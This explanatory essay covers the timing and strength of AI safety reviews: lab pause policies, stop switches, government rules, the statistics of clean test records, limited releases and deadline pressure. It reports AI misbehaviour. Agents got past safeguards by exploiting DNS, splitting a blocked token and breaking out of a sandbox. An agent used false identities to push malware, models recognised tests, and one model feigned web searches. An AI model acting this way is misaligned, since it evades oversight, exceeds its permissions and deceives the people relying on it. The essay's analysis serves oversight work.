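OpenAI returned to a stage it had already cleared after two incidents in 2026. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes limited internal use of a model trained for very long tasks, during which staff saw new kinds of failure that the tests before deployment had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, added monitoring of whole sequences of actions, and then restored limited access. If reviews had been held only at milestones, the model would have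 stayed in use until the decision about external release.

The other incident happened in training on 20 September, when an agent working on a search task found a flaw in the set-up of DNS, the system that matches internet names to addresses, and used it to send a question to an outside chatbot. According to 日本時事新聞, monitoring caught this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop the work. OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October while it looked for the cause, and added blocks in two independent layers.

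OpenAI now has a tool called Control Room that stops a model's output within 35 seconds of an order from a person or a monitoring program. In September, most of the delay came after a person had started looking at the alert. A faster switch will help little in a case like that unless staff know in advance what they should stop without further discussion.

### The High and Critical thresholds

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets capability triggers in three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, meaning AI's ability to speed up AI research. Each area has two thresholds. A model is High if it could significantly increase the risk from an existing route to severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model is Critical if it could create a new kind of threat with no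 ready precedent.

In cybersecurity, a model is rated High if it can automate entire attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, and Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help.

These thresholds determine when safeguards must be ready. For a High model, OpenAI requires adequate safeguards before deployment and security controls during development. For a Critical model, it also requires safeguards against severe harm during development, even if it doesn't plan to release the model.

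A model rated High in cybersecurity needs safeguards against its own misalignment before OpenAI uses it internally on a large scale, but the only specific requirement listed for a model rated High in self-improvement is security controls. The lighter rule for self-improvement is odd, because such a model does its most consequential work inside the company, before any customer has it.

According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations can range from approving deployment to asking for more tests or stronger protections. OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject them. A NASA review board has roughly the same choices, and it also leaves the final decision to someone else.

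In April 2025 OpenAI had no standard for safeguards at the Critical level. It committed to halting further development of any model at that level until it had specified one. The rule is strict as written, but OpenAI itself sets the standard that would allow development to resume.

The rule already mattered in August 2026, when OpenAI held back its largest training run while Astra seemed likely to reach Critical. OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting its safety rules at the same time, so the rule was being revised just as a model approached the threshold. Karnofsky would expect this of rules written before anyone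 had such a model, but it makes the 2025 commitment weaker than it looked.

### A lower threshold for the regulators

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sets separate thresholds to meet California's frontier AI law and the EU's code of practice. The risks it covers include a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, far below the thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in the *Preparedness Framework*. A model could therefore require an assessment under the *Frontier Governance Framework* for a harm too small to count as severe under the *Preparedness Framework*.

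The framework for regulators also addresses a common weakness of triggers, that tests can underestimate a model's abilities. People may find better ways of using a model after testing, so OpenAI treats a single measurement as the least the model can do. It has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold, even without direct evidence, because it couldn't rule that out.

When OpenAI accepts a risk, it records its reasons, along with foreseeable conditions under which those reasons would no longer hold. This is useful because each condition can trigger a new review. For example, the hospital might approve the assistant because one nurse covers no more than eight patients at night. Unless it writes that limit down so that a manager who cuts the night staff can see that the approval no longer applies, the approval will probably stay in force after the cut.

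In an essay of 30 November 2026, described in Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026), OpenAI proposed a different kind of threshold for the whole industry. Developers would have to show sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. OpenAI favours basing these thresholds on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text (lower is better), alongside other evaluations. The criteria for the first threshold would focus on whether people can still monitor the models.

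Developers can measure perplexity throughout training, but it is a property of the model alone. It would not change if a developer gave the model a command line, a shared message board and a thousand copies of itself. Developers can use a perplexity threshold to identify new models that need review, but they need other triggers for new uses of an existing model.

### Permission to continue training

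On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that safety documentation should come earlier, with developers required to produce it in structured form before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, the documentation would amount to a safety case. OpenAI calls this an "aspirational north star" and accepts that it will be hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power, because new abilities emerge at each level of capability. Its first guidelines cover technical safeguards, operating practices and the investigation of incidents in which a model misbehaved.

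A safety case made only before a training run starts has to rely on smaller runs and forecasts. If the developer has to justify continuing the run, it can also use tests of checkpoints and monitoring data recorded so far.

Control Room gives this requirement some force. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, explains the steps:

1. A researcher starts a job, such as a training experiment or an evaluation. If models act as agents in the job, OpenAI requires a link to an approved safety case.
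2. The job asks Control Room for an identification number.
3. Whenever the job needs output from a model, it sends this number to the software that runs the model, which checks with Control Room that the job may continue.
4. If someone stops the job, Control Room refuses all its later requests. If Control Room itself breaks down, every job loses access.

The check is built into the software that runs the models, so it still applies if a researcher forgets to include a stop button in an experiment. The hospital could do the same by having its ordering software reject every order from a version of the assistant that has no current approval.

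Software of this kind can check that an approval exists, but not whether it was sensible. In September OpenAI described a full "safety case" as a goal, but by November it was asking for an approved one for every research job with agents. The term presumably also covers everyday documents that are much shorter than the ones OpenAI hopes to write eventually. OpenAI's November account says that asking for stronger evidence of alignment throughout training slows its releases.

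### Anthropic's reports and its 14-day wait

Anthropic publishes risk reports in which it assesses the dangers of its models and explains its protections. Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, cites a remark by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that the company's model cards and risk reports run to hundreds of pages but that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Such a report, like published benchmark scores, becomes part of a review only when someone who could refuse approval has to read it before a decision.

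*All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025), a comparison on the forum LessWrong, lists escalation of high-risk cases to Anthropic's board and to its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to protect the company's public mission. Global News, carrying a Reuters report of 30 November 2026, says that Anthropic has also pushed back the full internal deployment of one frontier model, and that it delayed pre-training of its next model to work on security.

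The same report describes a new rule under which Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make future models more capable. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, presents this as a step towards a law with five elements, including risk assessment, testing and speed limits on AI that improves itself. He proposes that the law set a wait of 60 to 90 days. He says that Anthropic may lengthen its own wait, and that even a short one prevents a new model from being used immediately to develop its successor.

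Anthropic promises not to apply the model to research "aimed at improving the capabilities of future AI models", according to the wording quoted in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026). The rule still allows other internal uses, such as looking for security flaws, and staff can continue capability research with the previous model.

Olle Häggström, a critic of Anthropic's plans, thinks the 14-day wait is absurdly short. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that there would be six more generations of Claude between the start of rapid self-improvement and a dangerous level of capability. The six waits would total 84 days.

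The effect may be even smaller than this. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, added the waits to a model of AI progress by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In the model, a 14-day wait delayed superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait delayed it by 126. The delays are short because research continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the one being held for review. The figures depend on the group's assumptions about how AI speeds up research, which nobody has been able to test, but the reason the delays are short doesn't depend much on the exact numbers.

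The wait also falls short as a schedule for reviews. It leaves time for one, but the quoted promise doesn't require anyone to examine the model during the 14 days or approve it on the fifteenth. If the hospital kept each new version of the model off the wards for two weeks but assigned nobody to test it, patients would be no safer on the first day of use. Two weeks might be enough to repeat a prepared set of tests, but would be too short to discover how a group of agents behaves over a month-long task.

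Under the 2025 version of Google DeepMind's published practice, as quoted in *All the lab's AI safety plans*, the company draws up a response plan once a model reaches an "alert threshold". Corporate bodies such as its AGI Safety Council or its Responsibility and Safety Council then review and approve the plan. So the councils decide what to do about a dangerous capability after a test has revealed it. This process wouldn't alert them to a hazard that doesn't show up as a capability, such as a shared package store.

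### Review dates in public rules

Governments have also begun to fix times for review, with very different degrees of force.

The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, gives developers a way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories agree to assess severe risks throughout a model's life and to give their evaluators adequate time. They also agree to send the EU's AI Office a report on the model before putting it on the market, and to update the report at least every six months for their most capable models.

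OpenAI's public summary of how it complies is a little looser. The *Frontier Governance Framework* says that risk assessment "may take place throughout a model's lifecycle". OpenAI applies the process to models it has released, and to internal ones only in some cases, where the risk is that a model gets around human oversight. It also thinks that some risks, such as the use of models in influence operations, are easier to deal with by monitoring after release than by testing beforehand. That is reasonable for a hazard that depends on who uses the model and how, but it means that the report before release will contain little about it.

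In the United States, President Trump signed an order on 2 June 2026 that asks developers to give the government access to certain models before release. R&D World reports that the access lasts up to 30 days and comes before the developer gives the model to "other trusted partners". The government therefore gets access before even a limited release, though the developer's staff may already have been using the model for months. The order applies to models above a certain level of cyber capability, measured by a classified benchmark, and leaves the administration to define which models qualify.

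The government has at most 30 days, and the arrangement is voluntary. Officials who found a serious hazard could advise the developer to wait, but the framework gives them no power to require it. The order would not cover a model with modest hacking ability, even if it had great influence over hospital orders.

Rules for governments' own systems go further in one respect by requiring two reviews. Under the 2023 edition of the US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, which covers autonomous weapons, senior officials must approve certain weapons before formal development begins and again before the forces field them. The early review can stop a bad idea before anyone has spent much on it. At the later review, officials can see test results and the operators' training and procedures.

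Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making applies the same principle to software that federal departments use to make or support decisions about people. A department fills in a questionnaire, the algorithmic impact assessment, at the start of design and again before production. The answers place the system at one of four impact levels. Higher levels bring stricter requirements, and at the highest level the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers, must approve the system.

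Much of this questionnaire would suit the hospital's first review. At the start of design, managers could say what the assistant may decide, whose records it uses and how easily someone could reverse a mistake, but not how often the model misses an allergy. Answering the questionnaire a second time would show them whether the design still matched their first answers. A department that never updated those answers would lose most of the benefit.

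### Which schedules cover the whole system

The Canadian and US defence rules cover the most complete systems because each starts from a particular use. Officials reviewing a weapon or a benefits program can ask who operates it, what it may do and whom it affects. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that engineers need a specific purpose to find hazards. This also matters for the timing of reviews, because an early review without a specific purpose can examine little besides a training plan.

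Rules for general models focus on the model itself. The US order depends on a cyber benchmark, and the EU code depends on the risks of a model that thousands of businesses may build into their products. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* falls between model review and whole-system review. Its thresholds are based on capability, but the Critical threshold for cybersecurity can cover a model with tools, and decisions under the framework take safeguards into account.

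OpenAI's three stages come closer to whole-system review, at least for systems inside the company. A review before internal deployment can examine the model together with the source code it can reach, the classifiers and the monitoring. Anthropic's wait restricts one use of the model and doesn't specify what reviewers should examine. Outside evaluators may broaden these reviews in future. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI has promised four organisations access to its checkpoints, code and monitoring systems.

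None of these schedules brings the developer and the hospital into the same review. The developer decides whether to release the system without knowing the wards, and the hospital then relies on whatever the developer chose to publish when deciding where to use it. For the hospital assistant, a full schedule would divide the decisions as follows.

| Stage | What exists to review | Evidence available | Decision at the gate | Who decides |
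|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept | A description of the assistant's purpose, users and authority | Preliminary hazard analysis; accidents in similar systems | Whether to go ahead, and with which protections | Hospital management, with the software company |
| Training | The training plan, the isolated computers and, later, checkpoints of the model | Smaller runs, forecasts, attempts to break the isolation, tests of checkpoints | Whether to start, continue or stop the run | The developer's leadership |
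| Post-training | A finished model with test versions of its tools and safeguards | Tests of capability, alignment and ease of monitoring | Whether the developer's staff may use it for real work | The developer's leadership, on the advice of a safety group |
| Internal deployment | The model with the company's real tools, data and staff | Alerts and logs from daily work; results from outside testers | Whether a restricted group outside may have it | The developer's leadership for the model; the hospital for its first ward |
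| Limited release | The whole assistant on one ward | Orders the nurses rejected, errors the pharmacist caught, incidents | Whether every ward may have it | Hospital management, after hearing from nurses and pharmacists |
| General release | The assistant in ordinary use across the hospital | Incident reports, notices of changes, six-monthly checks | Whether to keep, restrict or withdraw it | Hospital management for the assistant; the developer for the model |

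## What a limited release can find that earlier reviews cannot

A limited release gives a finished system to a restricted group before full deployment. By then the hospital assistant has passed several reviews, but no nurse has used it to treat a patient. Some harmful events are too rare to turn up in tests, and some users will do things no tester imagined, such as pasting a whole discharge letter into a box meant for the name of one drug. The ward may also have conditions that nobody thought to reproduce in the tests.

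### The arithmetic of a clean record

Suppose testers run n sessions and see no harmful event. If the sessions are independent and each has the same probability p of a harmful event, the chance of a clean record is

(1 − p)^n.

The 95% upper bound on p is the rate at which a clean record would happen only 5% of the time. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 gives

p ≈ 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

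Ten thousand clean sessions are therefore still consistent with a rate as high as 3 in 10,000. At 100 million sessions a day, that rate would mean 30,000 harmful events a day. The true rate may be much lower, or zero, but the testers can't tell from these sessions. To bring the bound down to one event a day, they would need 300 million clean sessions, as many as the public would run in three days.

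A limited release adds trials under real conditions. If one ward places 100 orders a day and none causes harm in 30 days, the upper bound on the rate of harmful orders is 1 in 1,000. But if the hospital then opens the assistant to 20 such wards, they would place 2,000 orders a day, and the hospital could still expect up to two harmful orders a day.

The formula fails if the trials are not independent. Testers who ask 100 questions 100 times each run 10,000 sessions but learn about only 100 situations. The bound on the share of new situations that cause trouble is then closer to 3 in 100.

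The bound also fails if the trials are not typical. A month with no recorded harm on an adult ward is weak evidence about children, whose doses the assistant's filter can't check properly. The bound also assumes that someone notices every harmful order. If the pharmacist recognises only half of them, it doubles to 6/n.

### Forecasting from small samples

Researchers have recently developed ways to estimate rare behaviour without running millions of sessions. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, first showed how much a small test can miss. They gave five small open models 313 harmful requests, such as one for help with an email that tricks people into revealing their bank details. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.6% of the requests when it gave only its most likely answer, but when it gave 10,000 varied answers to each request,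 it produced at least one harmful answer for 74% of the requests.

Angell and colleagues avoid collecting most of those answers by altering the model's internal activity so that it gives harmful answers more often, then correcting for the change. If the altered model is 200 times as likely as the original to write a particular harmful answer, they count it as 1/200 of a harmful answer. The method needed a tenth to a twentieth as many answers as ordinary testing. It could estimate a probability of about 1 in 10,000 from 500 answers, whereas 500 answers from the original model would probably include no harmful ones.

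The method needs access to the model's internals, which the hospital wouldn't have. Angell and colleagues also found that an innocent rewording of a request could change the probability of harm by several orders of magnitude, so reviewers can infer little about one wording from a precise figure for another.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) forecasts how the risk of unwanted behaviour changes as a model is asked more distinct questions. It estimates, for each question, the chance that a single answer shows the behaviour. Most of the risk comes from the few questions with the highest chances, and these highest chances rise in a fairly regular way as the set of questions grows.

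For example, suppose a developer tests 1,000 questions. The worst 1% each have at least a 10⁻⁶ chance of producing a harmful answer, and the worst 0.1% have at least a 10⁻⁴ chance, so the exponent shrinks by a third, from 6 to 4. Under the power law that Jones and colleagues use, it shrinks by another third with each tenfold increase in questions, to about 2.7 for the worst question in 10,000 and 1.8 for the worst in 100,000. The worst question in 100,000 would produce a harmful answer about once in 60 tries, even though the developer probably saw no harmful answers in its test.

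When Jones and colleagues used 900 questions to forecast misuse across 90,000, 86% of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. A developer could use such forecasts to anticipate trouble, but not to determine whether to expect three incidents a week or thirty. Jones and colleagues forecast at most a thousandfold increase in scale. They also drew the test questions and the later ones from the same source, so they did not test what happens when users start asking new kinds of questions. They suggest updating the forecasts during deployment, which would suit a limited release because each day of use provides a fresh sample.

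A developer with an earlier product can also use old conversations from it as a sample. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes how OpenAI does this. OpenAI takes real ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed, cuts each one off after a user's message, and has the new model write the next reply. Graders then count how often the replies show each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour.

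Across several releases in the GPT-5 series, the simulation usually predicted whether a misbehaviour would become more or less common when its rate changed by a factor of 1.5 or more. In the 13 such cases where Williams and colleagues could compare it with OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts, the simulation was right 12 times and the prompts seven times. But for GPT-5.4, over all 20 categories, the simulation was no better than assuming that the new model would misbehave as often as the old one. Its worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had done a search. It predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of the largest errors to differences between the simulated and the real software, and only a small part to changes in what users asked.

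Simulations are still likely to miss rare disasters. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. The simulation of ChatGPT also left out business accounts, conversations with attached files, and products that other companies build on OpenAI's models. The hospital assistant is one of those products, so OpenAI's sample would contain nothing like it.

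### Conditions in the clinic

Google's eye-screening system is an early case in which real use revealed problems that laboratory tests had not. The system examines photographs for diabetic retinopathy, a disease of the retina that can blind people with diabetes. In the laboratory, it was about as accurate as specialists. *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy* (Beede et al., 2020) then examined its use in 11 clinics in Thailand.

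Nurses took the photographs, often in rooms they couldn't make dark enough for a clear picture. The system rejected images that were too poor to grade, which came to 393 of 1,838 (21%) in the first six months. This was sensible because a guess based on a blurred image could miss the disease, but the study's rules required patients with rejected images to see a specialist elsewhere. That could mean a long journey and a day off work for someone with healthy eyes, so some nurses discouraged patients from taking part. The clinics also had to upload every image, and slow internet connections held up the queue.

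Google's team later changed the rules so that a specialist would review rejected images before anyone referred the patient elsewhere. The model's accuracy had not changed, and improving it would not have made the photographs brighter.

The study has limits as evidence for limited release. Beede and colleagues observed and interviewed people at work but did not measure how many patients lost their sight. A visit to the clinics with a camera could also have revealed the badly lit rooms and slow connections before the system screened anyone. But it would have been hard to predict that nurses, after seeing the trouble rejected images caused, would steer patients away from the study.

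### Models that recognise a test

A language model may behave differently when it can tell that it is being tested. Williams and colleagues measured how easily GPT-5.2 can tell by giving it complete records of its own earlier work and asking whether each came from a test or from ordinary use. It classified between 98.9% and 100% of the records from each conventional test as tests, but only 5.4% of those from real conversations. Many tests were recognizable from obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called "solution.py".

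These figures show what the model can recognise when asked, but it raises the subject much less often unprompted. In tests of whether it would cheat at its task, it recognised every record as a test when asked, but its original reasoning had mentioned a test of its alignment in only 1.2% of cases. Its reasoning mentioned one in 26.8% of cases in tests for scheming, meaning secretly working against its developers, and in 0.018% of cases in real use. A developer that counts only the cases where a model mentions a test could therefore greatly underestimate its ability to recognise one.

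In September 2026, OpenAI suggested that developers track how often models recognise tests and block further progress when the rate exceeds a set level, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. Another remedy is to make the tests more realistic. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of simulated conversations as tests, almost the same share as for real conversations, because the simulations began with real users' words.

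In principle, a limited release avoids the problem of models recognising tests, because the use is real. But a model can mistake real use for a test, as Claude Mythos 5 did in one of Anthropic's cybersecurity incidents. Making tests more realistic may make this mistake more common, because the model has fewer clues for telling the two apart.

### When a realistic test does harm

The most realistic way to test an agent is to connect it to real systems, but then the test can cause the harm it is meant to predict. This happened to the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models before and after release. Its *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a hacking exercise in July 2026, in which agents had to break into a simulated network. The developers' cyber safeguards were switched off, and the agents had a live internet connection for downloading tools.

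In ten of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several false identities and used them to press one maintainer to accept the code. The maintainer refused. A security alert on 28 July led staff to the agent, and they stopped all the runs within an hour, but the behaviour had begun three days earlier.

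UK AISI says it has found no resulting real-world harm, though some actions had limited effects. Herald Business' *AI agents met on the real internet* reports, citing the technical account, that the agents' malware ran in at least 53 repositories on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The harm was small partly because people were careful. A member of the public who suspected the code was malicious opened it in an isolated environment.

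Recognising a test did not fully explain the agent's misbehaviour. According to Herald Business, Mythos 5 at first thought that the whole internet might be a simulation, then concluded that GitHub was probably real and carried on. UK AISI could not establish exactly when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people. It also found that faulty instructions in some runs made the task look impossible without breaking the rules, but in other runs the agent misbehaved even though it had everything it needed.

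The runs were not independent either, because one agent left messages and account details on GitHub that later agents found and used. If the first few runs had shown no problems, the 3/n formula would have given a misleading bound for the rest, since one agent could change the conditions for all later ones.

Singapore AISI's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) recommends that testers reproduce a system's real tools, safeguards and stored history while isolating it from live services. Williams and colleagues tried something similar for programming agents, using a second model to simulate the outside world's response to each command. Another model, asked to pick out the real session, at first chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, close to chance, once the simulating model had the original session, a copy of the code, past responses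 and read-only access to some services.

The hospital could build the same kind of copy, with an ordering system that accepts orders but sends nothing to the pharmacy. This would show whether the assistant places orders correctly, but not how a tired nurse responds to its hundredth proposal of the night. Finding that out is one of the main reasons to release the assistant on a single ward.

### Limited releases of AI models

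The best-known early example is GPT-2, OpenAI's text-writing model. In February 2019 OpenAI published only a small version, because it feared that people would use the full model to produce fake news and spam. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November. Anyone could download the small versions, while research groups, including one at Cornell University, studied the larger ones under agreements with OpenAI.

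During those nine months, the Cornell group found that readers considered the full model's text only slightly more credible than text from the version OpenAI had published in August. Another group showed that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda. The delay also gave people time to work on detecting machine-written text. OpenAI said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse and released the full model as planned. Other researchers had begun publishing their own copies by August, so OpenAI could no longer control the schedule alone.

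In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to a much smaller group through Project Glasswing. About 50 partners, including Microsoft, Apple and Google, received it to find and repair flaws in their software. According to R&D World, Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as an earlier Claude model had found. Together, the partners found more than 10,000 serious, previously unknown flaws.

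These results mostly concern flaws in other people's software. Repairing those flaws made a wider release of similar models less dangerous, but security engineers hunting for bugs are not typical users, so their work gives little evidence of how the model would behave in a school or on a hospital ward. The clearest effect that R&D World reports was on policy, since the new models helped prompt President Trump's June 2026 order on early government access.

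OpenAI moved faster with GPT-6 Astra, announcing at launch in September 2026 that a limited set of organisations would get the model first and paying ChatGPT users would follow within days. A few days are enough to find a fault that affects everyone, but not one that appears after a month of work. OpenAI limited the model's full hacking abilities to a small group of testers and made the public version refuse advanced hacking requests.

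OpenAI announced this restriction before the first organisations received the model, so it was based on earlier tests, not the limited release. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI decided on 7 August that Astra might have critical hacking abilities. By November OpenAI was also holding back a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

The clearest case of a limited release changing what followed is OpenAI's internal release of its model for very long tasks. OpenAI paused access after staff saw new failures. In one, a security scanner blocked the model from using a password-like token, so the model split the token into two pieces, disguised them and rejoined them later. Each step could pass as harmless, so OpenAI began to monitor whole sequences of actions. When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably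 more of the misbehaviour. Close monitoring and having staff with the authority to stop the release probably mattered more than the exact number of users.

### An experiment on the public

A limited release tests a system's safety on people. The patients on the first ward did not choose to take part, and some of those at risk may never use the system. In Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*, former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler compares models that cause damage before their release to a new aircraft that crashes on a test flight and lands on people who weren't passengers.

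The usual reply is that a small scale and the ability to switch the system off limit the harm. For many hazards, this is a matter of simple arithmetic:

expected harm = rate of harm × uses per day × days until someone stops it.

Suppose that 1 order in 1,000 harms a patient and the hospital takes a week to notice. Releasing the system to one ward with 100 orders a day would harm 0.7 patients on average in that week. Releasing it to 20 such wards at once would also be an experiment on patients, and would harm 14 on average.

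This is a strong argument for starting with one ward, but the hospital should still look for hazards in safer ways first. The assistant could spend a month proposing orders from live records while doctors continue to write the real ones. That would expose wrong units and missing allergies without putting anyone at risk. The hospital should also explain the release to patients on the first ward and have a pharmacist check every order, because a patient could still receive the wrong drug even if the average risk is low.

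The reply fails when a single use can do enormous harm. If a model gives one person workable instructions for a biological weapon, it hardly matters that only 50 people had access. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) gives priority to severe risks that are "instantaneous or irremediable", and switching a system off afterwards doesn't help with either kind.

It also fails when the effects spread beyond the restricted group or nobody can undo them. OpenAI could not have recalled GPT-2 from the people who had downloaded it. The long-task model once broke out of its sandbox and posted a research result on GitHub against its instructions. OpenAI quickly closed the post but says several people had already seen it and used the method in their own work. The method was a harmless way to train a small model faster, but patient records or code for an attack would have been just as hard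 to retrieve.

A limited release can miss slow harms because it may end before they appear. If nurses take a year to stop reading the assistant's reasons, a one-month trial will show no problem, and the hospital will extend the assistant to every ward, where the harm will then occur. To catch it, the hospital would have to keep measuring, long after the trial ended, how many planted errors the nurses notice.

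## How deadlines and budgets change a review

A longer trial finds more hazards, but with each extra week the developer pays more wages, loses sales and may lose its lead over a competitor. The fourth premise is that a review stays rigorous despite these pressures. A small model shows how strongly such pressures can affect a review even when everyone involved is honest and competent.

### The cheapest time to stop

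All the figures in this model are illustrative. Suppose a system has N hazards, and reviewers find them quickly at first and then more slowly as fewer remain. After t weeks they have found

N(1 − e^(−bt)),

where b measures how fast they work. If b is 0.25, they find about 22% of the remaining hazards each week. Each hazard they miss later causes harm costing D, and each week of delay costs c. The total cost is

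ct + DNe^(−bt).

Another week of review is worthwhile as long as it prevents more harm than the delay costs. The review prevents harm at a rate of bDNe^(−bt), which falls over time. It drops to c at

t* = (1/b) ln(NbD/c),

which is the cheapest time to stop. At that point c/(bD) hazards remain.

For a system with 20 hazards, where b is 0.25 and each missed hazard costs $10 million, the formula gives these results.

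| Cost of a week's delay | Length of review | Hazards missed |
|---|---|---|
| $5 million | 9.2 weeks | 2 |
| $10 million | 6.4 weeks | 4 |
| $25 million | 2.8 weeks | 10 |
| $50 million | No review | 20 |

Each time the cost of delay doubles, the cheapest review is 2.8 weeks shorter and misses twice as many hazards. The number missed doesn't depend on how many hazards there were at the start. The cheapest review would take longer for a system with 200 hazards than for one with 20, but it would miss two in either case.

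The model doesn't imply that longer reviews are always better. If the hospital assistant would prevent more medication errors than it causes, patients lose that benefit during each week of delay, and c should include that loss.

### When other people bear the harm

A developer rarely pays for all the harm its system causes. Patients bear some of it, and so do hospitals, insurers and people who never used the product. If the developer pays only a share s of D, the cheapest time for it to stop is

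(1/b) ln(NbsD/c),

and it misses c/(bsD) hazards.

In the first row of the table, a week's delay costs $5 million. If the developer pays a fifth of the harm, its cheapest review lasts 2.8 weeks and misses 10 hazards, the same result as if delay cost five times as much. Compared with the 9.2-week review, this saves the developer about $16 million but raises everyone else's losses from $16 million to $80 million. If the developer's share falls to a tenth, its cheapest choice is to hold no review.

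A developer with a conscience, or one that worries about its reputation, would review for longer than this. But a manager doesn't have to be reckless to choose a review that is too short for the public. One who honestly compares only the company's own costs will do so.

### Where the formula comes from

The curve for the number of hazards found comes from software engineering. Goel and Okumoto (1979), in *Time-Dependent Error-Detection Rate Model for Software Reliability and Other Performance Measures*, assumed that testers find faults at a rate proportional to the number remaining. If m is the number found so far, a the total and b a constant, then

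dm/dt = b(a − m),

and the solution is m = a(1 − e^(−bt)). Engineers call this a software reliability growth model. Goel and Okumoto fitted it to the fault log of a US Navy command system. From the first 26 faults they estimated a total of about 34, which is the number the log eventually reached. The following year they used the model to work out when to release software, weighing the cost of more testing against the cost of faults that users would find. Their answer has the same form as t*.

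The curve fits one log well, but it may not fit others. It also rests on assumptions that suit a hazard review less well, such as that every fault is equally easy to find. Suppose that 10 of the 20 hazards are easy to find, with b at 0.5, and 10 are hard, with b at 0.05. On average, a 9.2-week review finds nearly all the easy ones and 3.7 of the hard ones, while a 2.8-week review finds 7.5 of the easy ones and 1.3 of the hard ones. The shorter review misses about a quarter of the easy hazards that the longer one finds, and about two-thirds of the hard ones. Hazards that arise between components are likely to be among the hard ones, because testers have to assemble the system before they can see them.

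To use the formula, reviewers also need to know N, b and D. A software team can estimate the first two from its fault log, but a developer reviewing a new kind of AI system has no such log. The developer usually knows the cost of a week's delay much better than the cost of a hazard nobody has found, so the delay is likely to get more attention in a meeting.

### Ways to weaken a review without cancelling it

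Managers under pressure seldom cancel a review outright. In the hospital, they could weaken it in several less visible ways:

- Testers run fewer scenarios. They planned to use 400 patient records, including children and people on many drugs, but after a budget cut they use the 100 simplest.
- Testers examine an earlier version. They finish their work on the model the developer sent in March, and the ward receives the one it completed in May.
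- Tests of parts replace a test of the whole. Instead of a week's rehearsal with nurses, the software company tests the dose filter and demonstrates the approval screen separately.
- Managers waive findings. Reviewers report that the filter can't protect children, and the managers accept the risk "for launch" without setting a date for the repair.
- Staff keep doubts to themselves. A pharmacist thinks the nurses approve orders too quickly, but the launch date is on posters in the corridor and she says nothing.

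A review could have all five problems and still last nine weeks. Running only simple scenarios lowers b for the hazards that matter. A waiver leaves a known hazard in place. If the hospital waives a quarter of the 18 hazards its reviewers find in nine weeks, six or seven hazards remain instead of two.

### Drugs approved just before a deadline

The best-known measurement of deadline pressure on safety reviewers comes from medicine. In 1992 the US Congress let the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) charge drug companies fees to pay for more reviewers, and in return the FDA accepted target dates for its decisions. Critics said the law made the agency too dependent on the companies' money, according to Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008). A 1997 revision shortened the target for standard reviews to 10 months and kept the six-month target for priority drugs.

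The FDA aims to meet these targets for 90% of applications, but no law requires it to. The average review time still fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*.

In *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn studied approval times for new drugs from 1950 to 2004. They found that after the law took effect, approvals bunched up in the weeks before the deadlines. Compared with drugs approved at other times, those approved in the last two months before a deadline had 5.5 times the odds of later leaving the market for safety reasons and 4.4 times the odds of later receiving a black-box warning, the FDA's strongest.

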